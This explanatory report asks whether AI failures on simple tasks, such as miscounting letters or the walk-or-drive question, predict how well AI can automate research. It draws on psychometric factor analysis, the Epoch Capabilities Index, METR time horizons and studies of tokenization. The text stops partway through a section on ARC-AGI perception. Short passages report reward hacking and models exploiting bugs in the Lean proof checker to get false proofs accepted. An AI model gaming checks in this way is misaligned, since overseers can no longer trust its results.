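# Do AI failures on simple tasks predict how well AI can automate research?

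## What is being asked, and the statistics needed to answer it

Research automation is the use of AI to do AI research and development: choosing questions, designing and running experiments, writing code and interpreting results. AI models already do a growing part of this work. They write most of the code at leading laboratories and prove major theorems. They are also prone to simple failures, meaning failures on tasks that most adults do easily and reliably.

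*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. In some cases the systems outperformed human experts. Yet *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) reports that several leading chatbots failed on a simple question. Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, asked them whether to walk or drive when taking a car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they recommended walking. In 2024 ChatGPT counted only two of the three r's in "barrier", according to *Jagged Intelligence*, a social media post by Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers.

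How much weight such failures deserve matters because, as Chan and colleagues point out, research automation could speed up AI progress as a whole. That would bring forward both the benefits of AI and destructive capabilities, including some related to weapons of mass destruction.

### The stages of AI research

Chan and colleagues divide AI research into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which involves writing and debugging code and collecting or generating data. They run the experiments, which for a large training run means spreading the computation over many machines, watching for signs of failure and sometimes intervening mid-run. Then they analyse the results, which often suggest the next idea. AI can contribute at any stage, and automation comes in degrees, from a model that proposes hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers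 that carry out the whole process.

Existing benchmarks for these stages mainly cover software engineering, and there is little data on how well AI systems monitor training runs. Part of the reason is that tests can quickly show whether a program works, whereas choosing a research direction is a judgement task, meaning one whose success is hard to check quickly. High coding scores therefore don't show how much of the whole research process AI can take over. A failure on a simple task could likewise matter a great deal for one stage and very little for another.

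### Where the word "jagged" comes from

The phrase "jagged technological frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 product-development tasks, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster, and received higher ratings from graders. The other assignment was a brand strategy case that required reconciling spreadsheet data with clues in interview notes. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), 84.5% of consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who also received the introduction. GPT-4 handled the numbers but missed the clue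 in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

The frontier in that study is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does badly. It is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides. This differs somewhat from failure on simple tasks, because the brand strategy case was professional work that about one in seven consultants got wrong without AI, and because the experiment measured people using AI, not AI alone.

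Karpathy's phrase "jagged intelligence", coined in a 2024 post, is closer to this report's question. Karpathy listed mistakes that looked absurd next to the models' successes, such as judging 9.11 to be larger than 9.9, playing senseless moves at tic-tac-toe, and failing to see whether two circles overlap. He contrasted this with people, in whom many abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. He also called the problems "not fundamental issues", so he did not see them as proof of a permanent limit. Metz writes that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have since disappeared.

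In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning takes computers little computation, while basic perception takes a lot. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) recount this observation in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* and define jaggedness relative to people. A model has a jagged profile if its abilities are far above human level on some tasks and far below it on others. A model that beat the average person by the same margin on every task would have a smooth profile, however strange its internal workings.

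Morris and colleagues express each model's score as the number of standard deviations above or below the human average. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread around that average. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition, where the comparison group was experts, and 1.02 below it on a set of visual puzzles. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 above on the mathematics and 0.47 above on the puzzles. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model and only illustrate the method, but they show that a score below the human average can rise above it within one generation of models.

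### Three meanings of "predict"

The claim that simple failures predict research ability has at least three readings, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The question may be whether models that fail more simple tasks than other models also do worse at research. If so, a cheap test of simple tasks could help someone judge which of two new models would be better at research.

The claim may instead be about one model's level. If a chatbot recommends walking to the repair shop, should an observer conclude that its research ability is low, whatever other models can do?

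Forecasting progress over time is a separate question. It depends on whether AI could automate research while still failing at simple tasks, or whether developers must fix those failures first.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Suppose three models score 10%, 20% and 30% on simple tasks, and 70%, 80% and 90% on research tasks. The models rank in the same order on both, but it would be badly wrong to infer from the weakest model's 10% on simple tasks that it is hopeless at research, where it scores 70%.

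A good ranking also doesn't show which ability must come first. Among children of different ages, the taller ones tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but a child does not have to grow before learning a new word. Scores on simple tasks and research tasks could likewise rise together across several years of AI models without progress on either requiring progress on the other first.

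Conversely, a test that cannot rank current models may still measure an ability that research requires. If every current model lacked that ability, all of them would score zero, and research automation would be blocked until someone supplied it. Models may also be able to work around a real weakness. A model that miscounts letters can write a short program that counts them correctly, and Morris and colleagues caution that such tools can substantially change what both models and people achieve.

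### Correlation, factors and loadings

Claims about ranking are the natural territory of correlation. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. To compute it for two tests, take each model's distance from the average on the first test (x) and on the second (y), and then calculate

r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²),

where Σ means adding up over all the models. If the models that are above average on one test are also above average on the other, r is positive. If knowing one score gives no help in guessing the other by a straight-line rule, r is about 0.

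Calculating a correlation starts with subtracting the averages, so r doesn't measure how high or low the scores are overall. Adding 60 points to every research score, as in the imaginary example, leaves r unchanged.

Squaring the correlation between two tests gives the share of variance in one that the other explains. Variance measures how far scores spread around their average. If the correlation is 0.5, one test explains 25% of the variance in the other. The remaining 75% comes from other influences and chance, so even a fairly strong correlation can allow many exceptions.

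The English psychologist Charles Spearman applied this tool to human ability in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He compared children's ability to tell apart sensations in three senses with three people's ratings of their intelligence. All nine resulting correlations were positive, whereas about half should have been negative if the two were unrelated. The smallest was 0.25 and the average was 0.38. After correcting for measurement error, Spearman estimated the correlation at 0.54. This correction matters for AI as well, because a noisy test will correlate weakly with everything, even when the ability it measures is closely related to other abilities.

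Psychologists say a set of tests shows a positive manifold when scores on every pair of tests in the set are positively correlated. This pattern is one of the most replicated findings in their field. For example, people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on arithmetic and on puzzles with shapes.

Factor analysis summarizes such a pattern of correlations using a small number of underlying dimensions, called factors, that could reproduce it. Each test has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are related. A single factor that accounts for much of the shared variation across many tests is called a general factor. In people, it is called g.

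School data from the 1904 study, which cover classics, French, English, mathematics, telling musical pitches apart, and music, make a good worked example. Correlations ranged from 0.40, between pitch and music, to 0.83, between classics and French. Loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.65 for music to 0.96 for classics. If the general factor is all that two measures have in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. For classics and music, the product is 0.62 and the observed correlation was 0.63. The fit is looser for mathematics and pitch, where the product is 0.50 and the observed correlation was 0.45. Squaring a measure's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor explains, which is 92% for classics, 42% for music, and about 63% on average across the six.

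Modern batteries of intelligence tests give lower figures, with the general factor typically accounting for 40–60% of the variance, according to Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*. Researchers have since applied the same method to AI models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. To judge how well simple tasks predict a model's rank, we need their loadings on the general factor. A simple task with a loading of 0.9 would share 81% of its variance with the general factor, so failing it would be strong evidence of a model's rank. A task with a loading of 0.3 would share only 9%.

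### A summary of scores, or their cause

A general factor always summarises a set of scores, but psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about whether anything real causes the scores to correlate. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between a summary and a cause with two examples. If several mediocre thermometers take readings in many places, the factor extracted from those readings is temperature, which causes them. An economic index also condenses many figures into one, but no one thinks the index causes companies to prosper.

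In his own paper, Spearman treated a correlation as a sign of "something common" to two series of measurements, and he described working out the psychological nature of what they had in common as "a later and very different task".

At least two rival accounts explain a positive manifold without a general ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small mental processes. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap, so the general factor is a consequence of the correlations. In the other account, mutualism, separate abilities help one another grow. For example, vocabulary helps reasoning and vice versa. Van der Maas and colleagues describe a mathematical version in which each ability has its own independent ceiling, so differences between people have no single source, but a positive manifold still appears. If all the abilities help one another equally,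 the model implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings.

When several explanations imply the same correlations, measuring those correlations at a single time can't show which explanation is right, but following people over time can help. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, found that people with larger vocabularies went on to gain more in reasoning, and people with better reasoning went on to gain more in vocabulary. This fits mutualism better than a single general ability.

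The distinction determines how much we can infer about an AI's research ability from its failure on a simple task. If one general ability drives performance on everything, failing an easy task suggests that this ability is weak and that research should suffer too. If the general factor is only a summary, a model may lack one narrow process and be strong in all the rest. Conway and colleagues defend a theory of this second kind, a modern descendant of Thomson's. In their theory, a single test question can call on several kinds of process, and a failure in any one kind produces a wrong answer "regardless of the level of ability in other domains". A wrong answer to an easy question would then show that something was missing, but other tests would have to establish what it was and whether research needs it.

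Explaining why individuals differ also does not explain how any of them works. Van der Maas and colleagues remark that even if we know that hours of training explain why some people play chess better than others, we still know little about how anyone plays chess. Similarly, a general factor across AI models describes how the models differ, but it does not show that each model contains a single general faculty, so it cannot by itself support a judgment about one model's level of ability.

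### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the best-known single scale of model capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks. The underlying method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and adapts a technique from educational testing that makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

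expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its steepness. When C equals D, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. As C rises above D the score climbs towards 100%, and as C falls below D it sinks towards 0%, along an S-shaped curve. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the table of which model scored what on which benchmark. Release dates and computing power play no part in the estimate.

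Steepness determines how sharply a benchmark separates models whose ability is near its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML has a steepness of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a steepness of 0.21.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
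| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 more to do so on ARC-AGI. If scores on a task barely changed as capability rose, the task's steepness would be near zero and its results would give almost no information about C.

The numbers on the ECI scale are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum. Difficulty (D) means difficulty for AI models, and the fit uses no information about how hard people find a task. If most models fail a puzzle that any child can solve, the puzzle gets a high D, so a model can have a high ECI and still fail it. The formula gives an expected score over a whole benchmark. Even a model at 150 is expected to lose more than a quarter of the marks on ARC-AGI, so one wrong answer is weak evidence about its capability.

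Ho and colleagues say that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do, but they chose one for simplicity and to see whether it would be informative. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained on average 81% of the variance. Its errors follow a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a benchmark that involves images, and Google's Gemini models did better on it. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own domain, which could apply to a model built mainly for research.

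### Time horizon

Unlike the ECI, which compares models with one another, time horizon compares them with people. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and measured or estimated how long skilled people need for each. For example, choosing which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes eight hours. They then had AI models attempt the tasks and, for each model, fitted an S-shaped curve of success against the time people need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve shows a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best models had time horizons of around 50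 minutes, and that figure had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

Many readers misunderstand time horizon, and one of the paper's main authors later wrote a list of corrections for METR. Models usually finish tasks far faster than people do, so time horizon is not how long an AI can work on its own. The estimates are also imprecise. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Half the attempts at tasks as long as the horizon fail, and some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that people can hand over every task shorter than four hours.

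A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of task used to measure it. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, partly because of poor perception, and estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Within software, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with limited resources or changing environments, although performance on these tasks was improving at a similar rate. Research involves a lot of messy work, so a horizon measured on tidy tasks probably overstates how well a model can do research.

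Time horizon and the ECI agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of time horizon across models, whereas the typical single benchmark explained 62%. But both measures summarise broad performance, and neither is very informative about rare mistakes on easy tasks. METR explains that the fitted curve has too few parameters to fit its top end separately. A model that completes nearly all three-second tasks but fails a few strange ones is in that part of the curve. According to METR, estimating the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in every length range, almost none of them faulty.

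## The view that simple failures reveal a missing general ability

Some researchers take failures on simple tasks as a sign that AI models lack a general ability to understand a subject and cope with new problems. Their argument has four steps.

1. A person who understood a subject well enough to solve its hard problems would not fail its easy ones in the way that AI models do.
2. A model's success on hard problems must therefore rest on something narrower than understanding, such as stored knowledge or practised patterns.
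3. Research keeps producing situations that nobody has practised.
4. Research automation is therefore further off than benchmark scores suggest.

The strong form of this conclusion is that AI models have no real research ability and can only rearrange what people already know. The weak form is that they can do some research, but progress will be slower and less reliable than their scores imply, and people will still have to choose the problems and check the results. Most of the writers discussed here are closer to the weak form.

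### What exams show about people and about models

Melanie Mitchell's Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes much of the case for this view. Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, asks how a system that beats people at advanced mathematics can fail at elementary-school problems. One of her examples is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit small. He has 190 kiwis in total, because the small ones still count. When the researchers added irrelevant details like this to problems from a popular benchmark, every model they tested did substantially worse.

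Mitchell writes that a person's ability at one skill can often predict their ability at similar skills, but that this does not hold for AI. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to cases unlike the examples they learned from.

Mitchell gives several reasons why a model might score well on a test without understanding the material. The questions may have been in its training data. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A model may also rely on a shortcut. One neural network that classified skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because rulers had appeared more often beside malignant lesions in its training images.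 Exams for people may also be poor tests of a model because they are designed for candidates who have not memorised a large part of the internet.

Mitchell argues that AI may be unable to do a job even if it can do many of the job's tasks, because most jobs require people to see how tasks relate to one another and to adapt as things change. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would outdo radiologists within five years, but ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists.

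Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn the first step of the argument into a definition. Take a concept such as the haiku. An interpretation of it is a rule f that marks every relevant text x as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct rule. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so the set of human interpretations, Fₕ, is small. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

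if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore understand the concept, which is why a short exam can test a whole subject. But a model's interpretation may lie outside Fₕ, in which case it can answer every keystone question correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the legendary fake villages. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with "soft" where it needed a rhyme for "out". When asked, it said that the two words do not rhyme.

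The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at writing an example of it and 40% of the time at editing one. They also got about 27% of the questions wrong when sorting examples from non-examples, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

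These rates are high, but the models are old and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The assumption about people is also generous, since many students can recite the definition of an equilibrium in game theory but fail to find one.

The larger difficulty is that the same reasoning limits what a failure can prove. Exams work as a shortcut for testing people's understanding because human misunderstandings follow familiar patterns. If a model's misunderstandings don't, a model that defines a concept correctly may still be unable to use it. For the same reason, a model that gives a wrong answer about kiwis may not have the other weaknesses we would expect in a person who made that mistake. Likewise, if Mitchell is right that AI skills do not predict one another, failing at school arithmetic is poor evidence that a model will fail at research.

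So the failures are a good reason not to infer research ability from exam scores, but they do not show that the ability is absent. Mancoridis and colleagues note that a model's score on a sample of questions still predicts its score on more questions of the same kind. Determining whether a model can do research requires testing it on research tasks.

### Competence close to the training tasks

The argument that unreliable exams imply slow research automation needs an explanation of where models' skills come from. Jay Kruer gives a blunt explanation in a September 2026 blog post, *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*. The title refers to an AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

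According to Kruer, AI companies have a general recipe for teaching a model almost any specific task, if they can clearly measure how well the model does it. They have used the recipe on so many tasks that the model looks versatile, but its skill extends only to a "small neighborhood" around those tasks. Small changes to a familiar task can make the model fail outright or reward hack, which means satisfying the test without doing what the test was supposed to measure. In *A Bear Case*, Thane Ruthenis similarly describes AI competence as separate points in the space of problems, plus their immediate surroundings.

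Kruer's main conclusion is that in most fields AI would remain a fast, highly capable assistant that needs human supervision. To prevent reward hacking, someone has to specify exactly what counts as success, and few people are expert both in a subject and in writing specifications. Writing the specification can also take more work than doing the task. Kruer estimates that a typical processor project has about three engineers specifying and checking the design for every one designing it. Specifications often change, too, as people learn from trying to meet them. People could instead review what the AI produces, but they can't keep up with the volume, and even experts miss things.

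As evidence, Kruer points out that software companies still employ weak programmers who would score far below the models they supervise. This is suggestive, but companies also keep people because they know the business or can take responsibility for a decision. Ruthenis's claim about small neighbourhoods is harder to assess. He says models seem to generalise widely because we don't know what their training data contain. But outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on, so a sceptic can attribute almost any success to a similar task in the training data, which makes his own claim hard to test too.

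In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments, where AI models learn to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that all this preparation would be pointless if AI models were soon going to learn on the job as people do. His conclusion is about timing, and he calls himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term".

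### Learned knowledge and new problems

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has learned, from fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through an unfamiliar kind of problem. The two are positively correlated in people, so an exam that mostly tests learning also helps predict how a person will handle a new problem. One hypothesis is that this link is much weaker in language models, and that training gives them enormous crystallised intelligence but far less fluid intelligence than a person with the same exam results.

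This claim is milder than the old charge that models merely repeat their training data. On this view, training builds some general reasoning, and there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of intelligence. For example, a habit of checking one's assumptions is learned through practice and helps with new problems.

The ARC-AGI puzzles, designed to test fluid intelligence, give mixed evidence for this view. Models have reached roughly human scores on the second version of the test. But GPT-5.5 used 40,000 to 60,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per puzzle, about half the length of the first Harry Potter book, while people can solve most of the puzzles at a glance. Google's Gemini 3 also referred to the colours of squares when its input contained no colours, which suggests that it had already learned the format of the test. Still, these models solved puzzles they had probably not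 seen before. For research automation, the cost of a solution may matter more than whether the model found it the way a person would.

If the hypothesis is right, AI will improve fastest in areas where companies can collect or generate training data. AI research is one of those areas, because companies deliberately train models to do it. AI could then work like an excellent team of assistants but still need a senior researcher to decide which experiments to run. Research might become ten times faster after some years of hard work, an enormous change but a slower one than in many forecasts of runaway progress. Even a proponent of the hypothesis gave only about a 20% chance that a missing general ability would seriously slow AI progress compared with one well-known set of forecasts.

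Trying many approaches can also make up for weak fluid intelligence. An AI system that is bad at identifying the right approach can try thousands, at low cost and without getting tired, but this only helps if there is a way to tell which one worked.

### The barriers that experts name

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, asked experts what still prevented AI from automating most cognitive work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarises their answers. AISI mainly interviewed people who believe that scaling up language models will be enough to automate this work, so the barriers it lists do not come only from sceptics.

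The experts said that AI struggled with tasks whose results are hard to verify, tasks that take people a long time, and messy environments where other people and unexpected obstacles interfere. They also named poor reliability, difficulty learning on the job, and a lack of original insight. AISI's explanation of why hard-to-verify tasks are a problem is close to Kruer's. When developers can easily check an answer, they can reward the model for getting it right, and it improves. A strategic decision may take years to show results, and even then people may be unable to tell which choice caused them.

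The list doesn't include counting letters or driving to the repair shop. The closest item is unreliability, which AISI says can grow into larger failures when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent and any uncorrected error ruins the result, it has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing a 100-step task. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, its chance rises to about 90%. An occasional absurd mistake could therefore be disastrous for research or barely matter, depending on how well the model checks its own work.

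Most of AISI's experts agreed that AI's lack of original scientific insight was a major shortcoming. AI agents that wrote scientific papers had generally recycled existing ideas or pursued uninteresting hypotheses. This assessment, from Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues' full report, *Understanding AI Trajectories*, dates from September 2025, before the mathematical results of 2026. They add that more computing power had driven much of the progress on these limitations, and they were unsure how much further progress would depend on fundamental new ideas.

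For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Fifteen made a similar distinction between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can already produce plenty of both. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to spot those few. The student added that models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

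Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. The company researchers have more access to the newest models, but their employers profit from optimism. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, so the proportions may not be representative.

Chan and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI systems sometimes beat experts at picking the better of two ideas. This is evidence against the view that AI cannot judge research at all. Choosing between two finished proposals is much easier than finding a good direction among countless possible ones, but it is a form of research judgement.

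### Agency in games and in research

AISI's evidence about messy environments includes Project Vend, in which Anthropic put Claude in charge of a vending machine. The business did not make a profit. Some sceptics base an argument about automating research on results like this one and on language models' poor play in video games such as *Pokémon* and *NetHack*.

These activities require agency, the ability to pursue a goal over many steps while the surroundings change in response. Sceptics argue that the model's problem isn't a lack of knowledge, because a school student who knows less could run the vending machine better. Original research also requires pursuing a goal for months through dead ends and surprises. They see little reason to expect a model to do this in a laboratory if it can't pursue a goal in a children's game.

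A second part of the argument is that a model gullible enough for customers to talk it into bad deals might just as easily convince itself of a bad theory. Researchers have to notice when plausible reasoning has gone wrong, including their own.

The argument depends on agency being much the same in games and in research. A model may fail at a game because it misreads the screen, forgets what it did an hour ago, or has had little practice at games. Debugging a large program also requires pursuing a goal through many setbacks, and companies have given models a lot of practice at debugging.

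One proponent of the agency argument said in 2025 that they would change their mind if AI could handle realistic software tasks that take people 8 to 16 hours. After seeing the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, they conceded a bet on task lengths and wrote that highly advanced AI was now more likely than not to arrive very soon.

### What the 2026 proofs rule out

If models could only rearrange existing knowledge, they should not be able to solve problems that no one had been able to solve. Stored knowledge does explain some apparent discoveries. An AI solution to problem 897 from the mathematician Paul Erdős was essentially the same as one already in the literature. But AI solved another of his problems, number 728, more or less on its own, and nobody has found that result in earlier work, although similar results existed. The Navier–Stokes result is much harder to reconcile with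 the strong form of this view, because mathematicians had studied the problem for decades without finding a solution that a model could have memorised.

A defender of the strong form could reply that real research means inventing new concepts, not proving statements someone else has formulated. New definitions are a large part of mathematics, but this standard would also exclude much of human AI researchers' daily work, such as designing and debugging experiments and interpreting the results. AI could automate a great deal of research without inventing new concepts.

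Kruer accepts the Navier–Stokes result but argues that it is a special case, "the absolute best case scenario" for AI. The theorem specifies the task exactly, and mathematicians have had decades to examine it for mistakes. It also translates easily into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Bugs in Lean have let AI models get false proofs accepted, but it is still close to a perfect check. Most knowledge work has neither an exact goal nor such a reliable way to check the result.

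Kruer also suggests that these results may depend more on how many AI agents search at once than on how well each one reasons. The evidence is that small open models reproduced software vulnerabilities first found by Anthropic's much larger Mythos model. This is weak support, because a vulnerability is easier to find again than to find the first time.

Brute force is not a full explanation either. A proof checker can reject a wrong step, but it doesn't identify which correct steps lead toward a proof. If each stage allows ten valid next steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible 50-step routes, far too many to try. To find one that works, a model has to be good at picking out promising routes, which is part of what researchers mean by taste.

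The special-case reply therefore supports the weak form but not the strong one. AI research falls somewhere between pure mathematics and the work that Kruer thinks AI will struggle to do alone. A computer can often check whether a new training method worked, because the results are numbers such as an error rate or a benchmark score. But a large experiment can be very expensive, scores can rise for the wrong reasons, and no computer can certify that a question was worth asking. If the weak form is right, automation should move quickly where experiments are cheap and the measure of success is trustworthy, and slowly where people still have to decide what to measure.

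## The view that simple failures are local and say little about research

Sceptics start from the claim that anyone who could solve a subject's hard problems would not fail its easy ones. Their opponents attribute models' failures on easy problems to narrow causes, such as the way a model receives text or images. If each cause affects only a limited range of tasks, a model that miscounts letters may still be good at designing experiments.

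### When a failure counts against an ability

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine a common argument that a language model lacks some ability. According to this argument, a model with the ability would succeed at every task for which the ability is enough, so a failure at one of these tasks should make us less confident that the model has it. They accept this reasoning provided that no equally good explanation of the failure is consistent with the model having the ability.

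People sometimes get simple questions wrong even though they are able to answer them. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. We don't conclude that they can't understand questions. Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a person is able to do, from performance, which is what the person does on a given occasion. Distraction or a heavy mental load can make performance fall short of competence.

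A failure on simple tasks can still be strong evidence that a system lacks the underlying ability. Grzankowski and colleagues imagine a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. Memorisation explains that pattern better than an understanding of arithmetic. To choose between explanations for a failure, researchers need to change the suspected cause while keeping the required reasoning the same, and see whether the failure goes away.

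Song, Han and Goodman (2026) survey the suspected causes in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. They trace counting errors to how models split up text, how they represent position, and what data they were trained on. They also describe weak short-term memory, difficulty suppressing habitual answers, and poor perception of images. They class many of these failures as "fundamental", meaning that the failures come from how developers build and train the models and appear across many tasks. This counts against the view that failures are local. But a flaw can be present in every model and still affect only a few kinds of task, so researchers need to test how widely each cause affects performance.

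### Letters inside tokens

Before a language model processes a text, a program cuts it into tokens, which are common strings of characters, and replaces each token with a number. It may cut "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then receives three numbers, which don't show how the tokens are spelled. To count the r's, it must have learned each token's spelling during training, and then add the one r in "str" to the two in "berry". Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a limit on perception rather than on thought.

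If tokens are the problem, models should count words much better than letters. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) had models count words and letters in short paragraphs, with five attempts at each. GPT-4o succeeded on every paragraph when counting a given word, but on only 15% when counting a given letter. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a letter usually appears many more times in a paragraph than a word does. OpenAI's o1, which works through problems step by step before it answers, scored 100% on both tasks, so tokens do not make counting letters impossible.

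*CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), a larger study, found a weaker link between tokenization and letter-counting errors. It tested seven models on questions about the letters in a large sample of words. When the models counted a letter, the correlation between a correct answer and the number of tokens in the word was only −0.05 on average, compared with −0.21 for the length of the word and −0.31 for the number of times the letter appeared. Tokens mattered more when the models had to locate a letter in the word. GPT-4o, the best of the seven, did worse when the letter was inside a long token.

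These correlations show whether the number of tokens in a word matters, but not how well a model would do if it could see the letters. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Markus N. (2026) came closer to testing this by building each token's spelling into the model's representation of it. The change improved spelling, which supports the token explanation. It also improved scores on standard benchmarks, which suggests that not seeing the spelling hurts models on more than questions about letters. But the models were very small, with at most 800 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

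There is also evidence that models encode more information about letters than they use in their answers. According to *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), LLaMA3-8B could spell 94% of its tokens correctly. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied small open models that did roughly no better than chance at counting letters. A simple classifier could read the correct count from the models' internal activity, but the last stages of processing made the correct answer less likely. This would mean that the models could count letters but failed to give the count in their answers. However, researchers trained the classifier on the correct counts, so it may have combined information that the models themselves never did.

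Models also miscount for reasons that have little to do with tokens. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports that models counted lists of random strings 7 to 24 percentage points more accurately than the comparison lists, although each random string took about four times as many tokens. In one test, a Qwen model given 11 items answered "12" 85% of the time, and it tended to give even numbers in general. The popular explanation that models miscount the letters in "strawberry" because of tokens is therefore too simple. But a preference for even numbers, like a problem with tokens, is little evidence that a model can't interpret an experiment.

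### Poorly seen images

The ARC-AGI puzzles ask for a rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and low scores on them are often cited as evidence that models reason badly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, suspected that models often fail to see the grids properly. They split the work into two stages on three sets of similar puzzles. A model first described each image in words, seeing only one image at a time so that the descriptions could not give away the rule. A model then used the descriptions to try to solve the puzzle.

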